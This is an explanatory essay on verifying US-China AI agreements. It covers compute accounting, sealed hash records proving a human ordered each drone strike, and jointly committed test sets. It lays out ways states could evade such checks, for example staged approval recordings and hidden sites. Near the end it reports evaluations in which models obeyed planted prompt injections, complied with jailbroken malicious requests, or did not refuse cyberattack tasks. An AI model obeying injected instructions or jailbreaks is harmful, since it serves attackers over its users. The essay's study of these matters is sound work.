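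Part of the case for several layers of checks is arithmetical. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheating state has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because one secret site could defeat both checks. If there were a 3 percent chance that the state had such a site, the overall chance of evasion would be about 4 percent, most of it due to the site.

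Scher and Thiergart (2024) put more emphasis on access. They judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Shih and colleagues treat their oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as complementary. Interviews seem to belong to the first group, cryptographic commitments to the second and monitored hardware to the third. Their paper has both Chinese and American authors, which makes it more likely that officials in both countries will take the same list seriously.

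Harack and colleagues give the clearest timetable. In July 2025, they rated data center rules as not yet verifiable, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They also estimated that a crash program could reach politically workable verification at a small number of important data centers in about one year, and that more robust systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. The estimates come from people who want the work to happen, and they depend on governments cooperating.

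Nearly a year and a half later, the public work is still at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that intercepts network traffic and repeats some of the computations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which makes Lucid's eventual results more credible than a company's own demonstration. The article reports no results from either project. Success on a rack would also not show that these methods work in a data center with tens of thousands of chips and a hostile owner.

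Governments have been slower than companies to show interest. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a reporting scheme that companies could start without a treaty. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran and what data it used. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, of how much computing went to customers and how much to making AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the summary. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not withstand serious cheating, but they think more measures could hold the error to about 6 percent.

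### Smaller training runs

Whether a 6 percent error is small depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

A data center with 100,000 such chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. If 6 percent of that, or 600,000 chip-days, is unexplained, the owner could not hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations in it, but could hide two runs of 10²⁵ operations, which need 290,000 chip-days each. Each time developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the accounting has to become ten times as accurate.

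Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov is correct, but higher use by the strongest models would only postpone the problem, because weaker models can also be dangerous and training methods keep improving.

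Some verification plans would cope better than others if training came to need fewer chips or were spread across small sites. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy 2,900 chips for 100 days, would still be covered, but one of 10²⁴ would not. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites, so their plan already requires inspectors to cover small data centres. This makes it more robust, but also more expensive and intrusive.

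One alternative is to limit what models can do instead of how much computing they use. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The neutral facility could in principle measure this and reveal only whether the model was within the limit. But pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code, so a state could pass the test and then make the model much more capable.

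Smaller training runs are less of a problem for checking claims about which model a known data center is *using*. A state that wants to serve an entire army or a million office workers still needs many chips to run the model, even if it needed few to train it.

### Hidden sites and closed bases

Even if all this equipment works, it might not catch a determined state, because a network device in a declared data center cannot detect computations in an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and inspectors could count them at the factory. But chips sold before the counting began are harder to find, and smugglers may divert new ones. Harack and colleagues estimate that there were a few million cutting-edge AI chips in 2025. If there were three million and inspectors lost track of 1 percent,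 the missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

States would need other ways to look for such a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten methods, from satellite images and electricity records to inspections of chip factories, along with ways to evade each. A data center that draws tens of megawatts is hard to conceal completely, but a state could place it beside an aluminum smelter or divide the work among several ordinary-looking buildings. A search would probably find a large program but would probably miss a small one.

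Armed forces are likely to refuse access even to known sites. Harack and colleagues expect the conflict between openness and security to be much harsher for military AI than for civilian AI, and suggest ways to reduce it. A state could keep its AI chips away from secret weapons, so that inspectors could visit the chips without seeing anything else. It could build military data centres in containers, which inspectors would examine before the army moved them to undisclosed locations. An agreement could also exempt a fixed number of sites from inspection at first, then reduce that number.

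Judging by history, exemptions tend to cover the most important activities. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, which produced a treaty that left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades. A US-China agreement that opened commercial data centers but exempted military ones could work exactly as written without showing either government whether the other's officers approve strikes.

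## Proving that a human controlled a weapon

Even if a state let foreigners inspect its armed drones, the inspectors could not see whether a person or software makes the decisions. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can have the same wings, cameras, radio and missiles. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

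A weapon's software can already find a vehicle in the camera image, track it, rank it against other targets and aim, then wait for a "go" signal from the operator. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting such a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. The change could be a single line of code, from "fire if the operator has approved" to "fire if the target score is above 0.9". An inspector would have to find that line, and the army could upload a different version the same evening.

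A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and mounting points under the wings are visible. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries own armed drones and will not soon give them up.

### The definition agreed in Geneva

In September 2026, the government experts who meet in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The description depends on what a system *can* do, which is the hardest property for outsiders to inspect. Read literally, it might cover a drone whose operators approve every shot, if the drone also has an unused automatic mode.

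The description also covers combinations of machines. One sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding. All 128 members must agree on the outcome, so any one of them can block a strong verification system.

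### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose checking the attack instead of the weapon. Under their rule, an accountable human must select each target and decide to attack it. The state would have to keep proof of this, as follows:

1. **Registration.** The state registers every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organization. One recording device goes on the operator's console and another on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call these devices "glass boxes", because everyone may know how their hardware and software work.
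2. **Identification.** The operator and the commander each carry a physical key that holds their identity, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
3. **Recording.** From just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the command to fire, the console stores what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon logs the launch and its time. The state keeps all these records itself.
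4. **Commitment.** The console's glass box calculates a hash of its record and adds the time of the command. This fixes the record without revealing the video.
5. **Linking.** The console sends the hash and time to the weapon immediately after the attack. The weapon's glass box stores them with the firing time and a hash of the weapon's own log. This shows that the console and the weapon were in contact.
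6. **Collection.** The treaty organization downloads the hashes and times during regular inspections, or through a secure connection to a national server.
7. **Opening.** Later, the organization can ask for the original record of a particular attack and check it against the hash.

Only the treaty organization could demand a record, so a rival state would have to report its suspicions to the organization. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed basing these demands on evidence of a violation. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud added a possible quota of random checks. In Altmann's 2024 version, the organization could choose attacks at random or respond to a challenge. It would usually do this within about a year, when the record no longer mattered to the fighting.

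The cryptography is the least controversial part. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that Richard Garwin proposed similar commitments in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so the extra equipment would cost little.

The scheme would leak slightly more than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. They write that anyone who broke into the organization's database would find only "strings of gibberish", but the database would also hold the times, so the thief would learn how many attacks the state had made and when. Harack and colleagues suggest bundling a day's or a week's commitments under a single hash, which would hide the number of attacks.

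### One strike, and how a false record would show

Suppose Northland, the sincere imaginary state, joins this scheme and accepts the draft rule that an officer must study each target for at least five minutes. On 3 March, one of its drones circles above a border road.

At 14:00:00 a truck appears on the officer's screen. At 14:05:40 the officer selects the truck and gives the command to fire. The console's glass box hashes the recording and gets a41f. (Real hashes are much longer.) The drone launches its missile at 14:05:42 and receives a41f from the console a second later. In April, inspectors download the entries from both boxes.

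In October the neighboring state complains that the truck was carrying farm workers and that a machine chose it as the target. The treaty organization asks Northland for the recording, hashes it and gets a41f, the console's hash, which is also stored in the drone's box. The command came two seconds before the launch. The match shows that the recording is the one that existed on 3 March, so assessors can watch it to check whether the officer had five minutes. If it also shows farm workers, Northland will have proved that a human controlled the strike and handed over evidence that the strike was illegal.

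| What a cheating state might do | What the inspectors would find |
|---|---|
| Edit the recording in September | Its hash is no longer a41f |
| Destroy the recording | A hash that no record matches |
| Let the drone fire alone | A launch with no hash from a console |
| Have an officer approve after the launch | A command time later than the firing time |
| Use an unregistered drone | No entry at all, only a crater or wreckage |
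| Film an officer who obeys a computer | Nothing wrong |

Comparing the times could mislead, because a cheap clock can drift by a second or two a day and the gap in this example is only two seconds. With a small change to the proposal, the command to fire could carry a hash of everything the console had recorded so far. The drone's box would log the hash before the launch, so nobody would need to compare two clocks.

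### Staged recordings

A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the recording afterward. Suppose Southland, the insincere imaginary state, wants to practice fighting without human approval. It could order an officer to press the button whenever a light comes on, and let software choose the targets. The hashes, times and keys would still be correct. Southland could also try to fake the video of the officer's hands by computer, but it would need to have the fake ready within seconds of the attack.

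Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann also writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Harack and colleagues doubt whether data an army stores in its own facilities would match what the weapon did.

The attacked state can help a little, because it knows what the missile hit. If the recording shows a dry road but it had rained all morning, the recording is suspect. This check would catch careless forgers but not the officer who obeys the light.

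The effectiveness of random checks depends on how often assessors can recognize a staged human decision. Suppose an army records 5,000 attacks, and 2 percent of them had no real human decision. If assessors could recognize every such case, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding one by opening about 150 records at random. If they recognized only one in ten, they would need to open about 1,500 for the same chance, and the army would probably object to showing outsiders nearly a third of its records.

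Human control is harder still to prove for single-use drones, because the weapon's box would not survive the explosion. Altmann wants the drone to send its data to the control station before impact, and the station would calculate both hashes. All the evidence would then come from the suspected state's own station. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work.

### Officers who approve without looking

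Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard for what counts as a real decision. The commander must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data, and must hold fire if the available information is insufficient. The operator must take an unmistakable action to attack the target, and a separate one to select it if there is any ambiguity. Much current military practice would probably fail this test, because software now cleans up the image and draws a box around the suspected target.

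The recording would at least show what was on the screen and how long the officer looked at it. Officers who spent three seconds on each target could not easily claim to have considered them. But the recording would look the same whether an officer spent five minutes considering a target or thinking about something else.

The scheme also makes carelessness harder to find because it records attacks but not the proposals that officers rejected. Suppose careful officers reject 5 in 100 of the targets that a machine proposes, and careless ones reject none. A careful group would approve 100 proposals in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so 100 straight approvals would be strong evidence of carelessness. The treaty organization could detect such a run only if the console also recorded rejections. Southland could respond by ordering its officers to reject every twentieth proposal,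 but it would then lose some real targets, and assessors might notice that the rejections made no sense.

### Lost links and storage

Enemies jam drones' radio links, which gives armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone. Under the rule, a drone that loses contact before the officer's command must hold fire. But if the link fails just after the command, the console's hash never reaches the drone, and an attack the officer ordered looks autonomous. Putting the hash inside the command would solve this problem too, since any drone that received permission to fire would also have the hash.

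A drone can also store records during a communications blackout and send them later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such a design for a hypothetical military search-and-rescue drone. An onboard chip checks each maneuver against rules loaded before launch, and the drone sends the records of those checks when it reconnects. The paper leaves lethal weapons to later work. The delayed records would be evidence of what the drone did, but not of human control if no human made the decision.

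Harack and colleagues worry that some weapons could not store enough data, especially those that operate alone for months or years. The problem depends mostly on how much the weapons have to record, and a rule that covers only attacks would avoid most of it. At 5 megabits per second, video of a six-minute attack takes up about 225 megabytes, so 10,000 attacks would fit on an ordinary disk. A year of continuous video from one underwater vehicle would take up nearly 20 terabytes.

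### Limits built into the weapon

Harack and colleagues also examine three ways to check the weapon itself before anyone uses it.

The owner could show that the weapon's AI cannot reach the firing circuit. A neutral inspector would study the wiring and design documents, then repeat the inspection for all weapons of that type, but would also learn much else about the weapon. Even then, the owner could get around this check by connecting a remote computer to the radio link and having it send the command to fire. An automatic system would then control a drone that was not itself autonomous. This workaround has a military drawback, because the drone would have to stay in contact with the computer and an enemy could still jam the link.

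Alternatively, the owner could show that the drone's processor, memory, internal connections or power supply is too weak for full autonomy. This would be fairly convincing for a sophisticated weapon that has to tell a tank from a bus, but less convincing for a crude one, since hobbyists have already built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves, as Kallenborn mentions. And as software becomes more efficient, a chip that was too weak when inspectors approved it may become strong enough for full autonomy.

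The third approach is to prove that an approved AI model is the one installed, using a form of attestation. An enemy could try to steal the model from a captured drone, so the drone would have to encrypt it with a key that never leaves the drone's own chip. Inspectors could then check the model's fingerprint without reading the model, perhaps even in wreckage. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that does this, but think several years of focused work might produce it. One version would avoid the software update problem by permanently tying a model to a single device, but few armies would accept a ban on updates during a war. Even proof that the right model was installed would not prove human control if the human approval step were in ordinary software outside the model.

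*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also points out that if a device can only report on a weapon and cannot restrain it, the owner could stop the verification and break its promise at any moment. The paper suggests the arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. That would do little to protect against Southland, which intends to stop reporting on the day it attacks.

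Because of these difficulties, Harack and colleagues give rules on AI-enabled weapons a low rating, "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Harack and colleagues note that Gubrud and Altmann's records need no speculative technology, but assessors who watched the recordings would still learn about the army's people, equipment and methods. A computer that judged the recordings and reported only whether they showed compliance would reduce this risk, but it would have to decide whether an officer's judgment was adequate, a standard lawyers cannot yet define precisely.

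### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn studies how drones behave in combat and what remains of them afterward, to find evidence without relying on a state to volunteer it.

A drone that changes targets in a fraction of a second is reacting faster than a remote operator could. This is not conclusive evidence of autonomy, because a human may have chosen the target and left only the final steering to the machine. Southland could also program its drones to wait a few seconds before they fire. But Altmann thinks that faster reaction is probably the strongest military reason to want autonomous weapons, so Southland would lose much of what it hoped to gain by adding a delay. Southland would still need fewer operators and be less vulnerable to jamming.

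The number of drones can also help indicate whether officers approved each target. If 300 drones attack moving vehicles within ten minutes, and each target needs five minutes of an officer's attention, the attacker needs 150 officers. If the targets are buildings, three officers could approve all 300 in the twelve hours before the attack. Kallenborn accepts a similar limit, since drones following preprogrammed routes can look like an autonomous swarm. He therefore suggests watching how a large group adapts to unexpected events.

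Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video from a drone's wreckage, and can examine its circuits. Kallenborn regards the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and the lack of a specialized AI chip as strong evidence that it did not. The presence of either component is much weaker evidence. If, to use invented rates, every remotely operated drone and 90 in 100 autonomous ones had a receiver, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of human control. A state that wanted to hide its autonomous drones would install receivers in all of them.

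Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, so there is plenty of wreckage to study. But Kallenborn concedes that military drones are harder to analyze than commercial ones, and that some encrypt their data or destroy themselves. He expects checks after use to deter the worst conduct and encourage better norms, but not to prevent all autonomous attacks.

The best-known suspected autonomous attack shows why human control is hard to prove. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have such technology. Both accounts are consistent with the same aircraft. A sealed record of the attack might have shown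 whether an operator gave a command, but no treaty required Turkey or its Libyan allies to keep one.

### Kendall's objection

A former US Air Force Secretary thinks that effective control of these weapons is impossible. Kendall, in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, makes roughly this argument:

1. Target detection, planning and similar functions improve gradually, with no natural line between permitted and forbidden automation. A distinction between defensive and offensive weapons fails too, since an automatic air defense system can shoot down an airliner.
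2. The one sharp boundary is the decision to fire, but in a modern weapon that decision is usually a digital signal.
3. A cheating state only has to give the software a way to send that signal itself, which is easy to do and to hide.
4. Preventing this would require extremely detailed design information and inspections, which states will not allow and could hardly carry out anyway.
5. Therefore no effective ban is possible.

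Gubrud and Altmann had accepted most of the third and fourth steps thirteen years earlier. In their working paper, they call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, but they argue that states can instead verify that a human controlled each attack. Gubrud thinks this would deter violations sufficiently, especially if states also inspected bases and used their intelligence agencies to look for large secret programs.

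This answer works well against the claim that nothing can be checked, because an army that cheated on the scheme through years of fighting would have to stage thousands of recordings, and any of its officers might later talk. It is much weaker in the case of a surprise attack. The treaty organization might not open the first false record until months after the war had started, when the violation could already have decided the outcome.

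Gubrud and Altmann also argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. Kendall's argument suggests a way around this. If states may automate everything except the final decision, they can openly test almost the whole system with an officer making that decision, and secretly record what the software would have done alone. The secret part of the program could then be very small.

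Another argument is that states regularly respect some weapons bans that have no verification, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. These precedents are not very reassuring, because an army loses little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas autonomous drones could determine who wins a battle. Gubrud and Altmann themselves list a weapon's military importance among the factors that determine how much verification a treaty needs.

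Kendall would rather hold people accountable for illegal attacks, whatever weapon they used. He suggests that designers, testers, commanders and politicians should all have a legal duty to make sure that a system obeys the laws of war, and that a named official should certify it, much as officials certify aircraft. To find out whether a commander, an operator or a programmer was responsible for a massacre, a prosecutor would still need much the same record that Gubrud and Altmann want states to keep. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme may therefore be worth having even if Kendall is right that a ban would fail.

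### Nuclear command

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. These methods can barely test that promise. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no attacks to sample, and proof after a launch that a computer had ordered it would come too late to protect anyone.

States could seal records of launch drills instead. A thousand drills in which officers turned the keys would show that a human procedure existed and that crews knew it, but not that there was no automatic mode as well. To rule that out, inspectors would have to examine the systems that carry launch orders. Few disclosures would be more dangerous for a state, since an enemy who understood those systems might block or forge an order.

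The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how long outsiders can remain unaware of a weapon system. Perimeter entered service in the 1980s and could send launch orders if a nuclear attack destroyed the country's leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The Western public learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War, largely from people who had worked on it.

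Some evidence could come from where a state stores its warheads. Researchers have proposed cryptographic commitments for warhead declarations, which would let a state commit to a record of its inventory now and reveal the details in stages. The declarations would show how many weapons the state has and where they are, but not who could launch them. If inspectors could also confirm that the warheads were stored away from the missiles, as most of China's were for decades, they would know that no computer could start a nuclear war by itself. A state that keeps armed missiles at sea or ready in silos could not offer this evidence without changing how it deters an attack.

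A verified human decision might still be uninformed. Suppose software warns a president that missiles will arrive in ten minutes. The president alone can order a launch, but has no time to find out whether the warning is false. A launch order would satisfy a promise that humans make the decision, but it would fail Gubrud and Altmann's standard that a commander must not depend on a machine's assessment.

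The better reason to believe the promise is that leaders have strong motives to keep it. Few would want a computer, or the officers who program it, to be able to start a nuclear war without them. That motive is weakest in a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation.

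## Shared test sets

A record of an attack can reveal a violation only after the attack, but testing the AI beforehand could give an earlier warning. A *shared test set* is a collection of test cases that two or more states agree to run on AI systems. For a drone's targeting model, one case might be ten seconds of video in which soldiers surrender beside a truck. The model would fail if it proposed them as a target.

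The result shows how one version of a model behaved on those cases. Without attestation, it does not show that the army's drones run the same version. It also provides no evidence about the officers, who might approve a bad proposal without reviewing it.

### Questions that neither side can rig

A developer can train its model on the answers if states publish the questions in advance. But if one state keeps the questions secret, the other has to trust it to ask fair questions and grade the model's answers honestly.

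Scores can depend heavily on who picks the questions. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests, it performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier.

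DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and the American model Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret, they scored 44 and 60. V4 Pro's larger drop is not enough to show that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, fell just as steeply, from 73 percent to 41. PortBench tasks involve rewriting programs in another programming language, which may be harder for models of this class. Companies also prefer to report tests they do well on.

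Keeping test questions secret also causes disputes. Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that nobody outside the US government can reproduce the results of CAISI's private benchmarks. The tester also controls the set-up. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics questions. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A hostile tester could have left the prompt out and published the lower scores.

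Cryptographic commitments can keep questions secret until the run and show afterward that nobody changed them. Suppose Northland, the sincere imaginary state, says that its targeting model does not propose surrendering soldiers, and Southland wants to check. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Rules.** The two states agree on what counts as a failure, who grades, and which settings and instructions the model gets.
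2. **Model.** Northland gives Southland a hash of the model, so it cannot substitute another one later.
3. **Questions.** Each state writes 2,000 cases, adds a long random number to each, and gives the other the hashes.
4. **Fairness check.** The states jointly draw half of each side's cases at random and open them. Either can object to cases that are misleading or off the subject.
5. **Run.** The model answers the unopened cases on a computer that both states have inspected and are watching.
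6. **Reveal.** Each state opens its remaining cases. The other checks them against the hashes and grades the answers.

The fourth step makes it risky to include trick questions. If five of Southland's 2,000 cases were unfair, the chance that none would be in the opened half is about 3 percent. Northland could still have trained its model on its own cases before the second step, so only Southland's cases test it. Northland's cases are useful for comparison. If the model passes all of them and fails a tenth of Southland's, either Northland trained the model on its own cases or the two states have different ideas of a fair question.

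The procedure has two drawbacks. The states can use each case only once, because both sides know it after the reveal. Southland's questions would also show Northland what Southland worries about.

The nearest precedent is a modest one, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI reports that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before testing and did not pick them based on the results. Committing in advance removes one way to slant a test, but DeepSeek has to trust CAISI that it did so. If CAISI had published a hash of the benchmark list beforehand, anyone could have confirmed it.

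### How much a clean run proves

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling missiles, but run in reverse. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the highest *p* that would still produce a clean run of *n* cases 5 percent of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this is very nearly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. After *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials put it below 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 uses. The states would need 300,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in 100,000. A single failure in a thousand trials raises the limit to about 470 in 100,000.

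A clean run on a shared test set gives only an upper limit on a model's failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. But it barely distinguishes a very good model from a perfect one. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass all of a thousand test cases about 90 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favor of perfection is only 1.1. A model that fails once in a hundred cases would almost never pass them all. Test sets of practical size are therefore better at exposing frequent failures than at ruling out rare ones, which can be serious when the system is a weapon.

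The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the thousand cases are 50 scenes, each filmed from 20 angles, and the model gives the same result from every angle, the states have in effect run only 50 trials. The ceiling rises to about 6 percent, or 6,000 failures in 100,000 uses.

It also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 5 percent of a drone's real missions face heavy jamming, the model fails in a fifth of those, and the test set contains no jamming. The model could pass every test and still fail in 1,000 of 100,000 missions, more than three times the supposed maximum. Peacetime testers can only guess what share of wartime missions will involve jamming, smoke or new kinds of decoy.

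### Tests that allies run together

Allies have begun to practice joint testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has completed three joint exercises, starting with a pilot in 2024.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, joined by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The participants tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. CAISI's censorship scores for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking also differed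 by language. A test set written only in English could therefore miss failures that appear in Chinese.

The third exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the exercise's purpose as aligning the participants' approaches. The participants were practising testing together, and none was trying to show that another's claims were false. Neither the United States nor China appears in the list of participants for the second or third exercise.

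Even friendly testers can disagree about what they saw. After the third exercise, Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine work with no attacker. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) warn that automated and human graders may reach different verdicts because they interpret the task and its context differently.

Such disagreements would quickly make the 3/*n* rule unusable. If two states dispute the grading of just 2 percent of a thousand cases, they have 20 possible failures to argue about and can no longer agree that the run had none. Rivals would do better with questions that leave little to judge, such as whether a drone's software asked for approval before sending the firing signal. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an agent showed proper discretion with a colleague's medical records.

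### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has already tested Chinese models without China's help, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran the model on its own servers, which required no treaty, visit or permission. Before running its own tests, it reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to rule out errors in the set-up. The Chinese government could not do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret.

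CAISI published its first such evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these main safety results:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
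- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In announcing the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese reader had good reason to wonder whether his department would have published results favorable to Chinese AI.

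Hartford, who develops open models and therefore has a stake in the matter, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. One of the four American models tested, gpt-oss, is open, so Hartford is wrong to complain that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. Hartford is right that the test of political narratives looked for Chinese government bias and had no counterpart for American bias. If both governments had written questions, as in the procedure above, the test would probably have covered both kinds of bias.

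In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower the scores, and their safety with those safeguards on, as ordinary customers receive them. It tested the Chinese models without extra safeguards, as someone who downloads them would run them. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they show the American models at their most capable in one comparison and at their safest in the other.

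The later reports are easier to trust because they include results that do not help sell American models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But the model did not refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working cyberattack.

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. On ExploitBench, 41 tasks about attacking the software engine inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the American models averaged 76 percent. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*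 that these American models are unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models managed it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. By the same arithmetic as before, no successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The test therefore shows convincingly that Kimi K3 was weaker, but not that it could never succeed. The institutes also caution that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

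GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own July report and 24 percent in the joint one, which suggests that such scores have limited precision. The difference is unimportant for ranking models, but two governments that had agreed on a limit of 22 percent would disagree about whether the model exceeded it.

Chinese officials have mostly responded to the politics surrounding these models. In February 2025, before the first CAISI evaluation, a Foreign Ministry spokesman opposed "overstretching national security concepts" when asked about DeepSeek, as MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025) reports. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected an American accusation that the company had trained the model on the outputs of American ones. The ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson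 Answers Reporter's Question*, did not address the model's scores.

Chinese commentators are also wary of plans to expand the testing. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In its introduction to a translation of the think tank's report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) called it a product of confrontational thinking. Three days is enough to run a standard set of benchmarks, but it would leave a developer almost no time to dispute a mistake.

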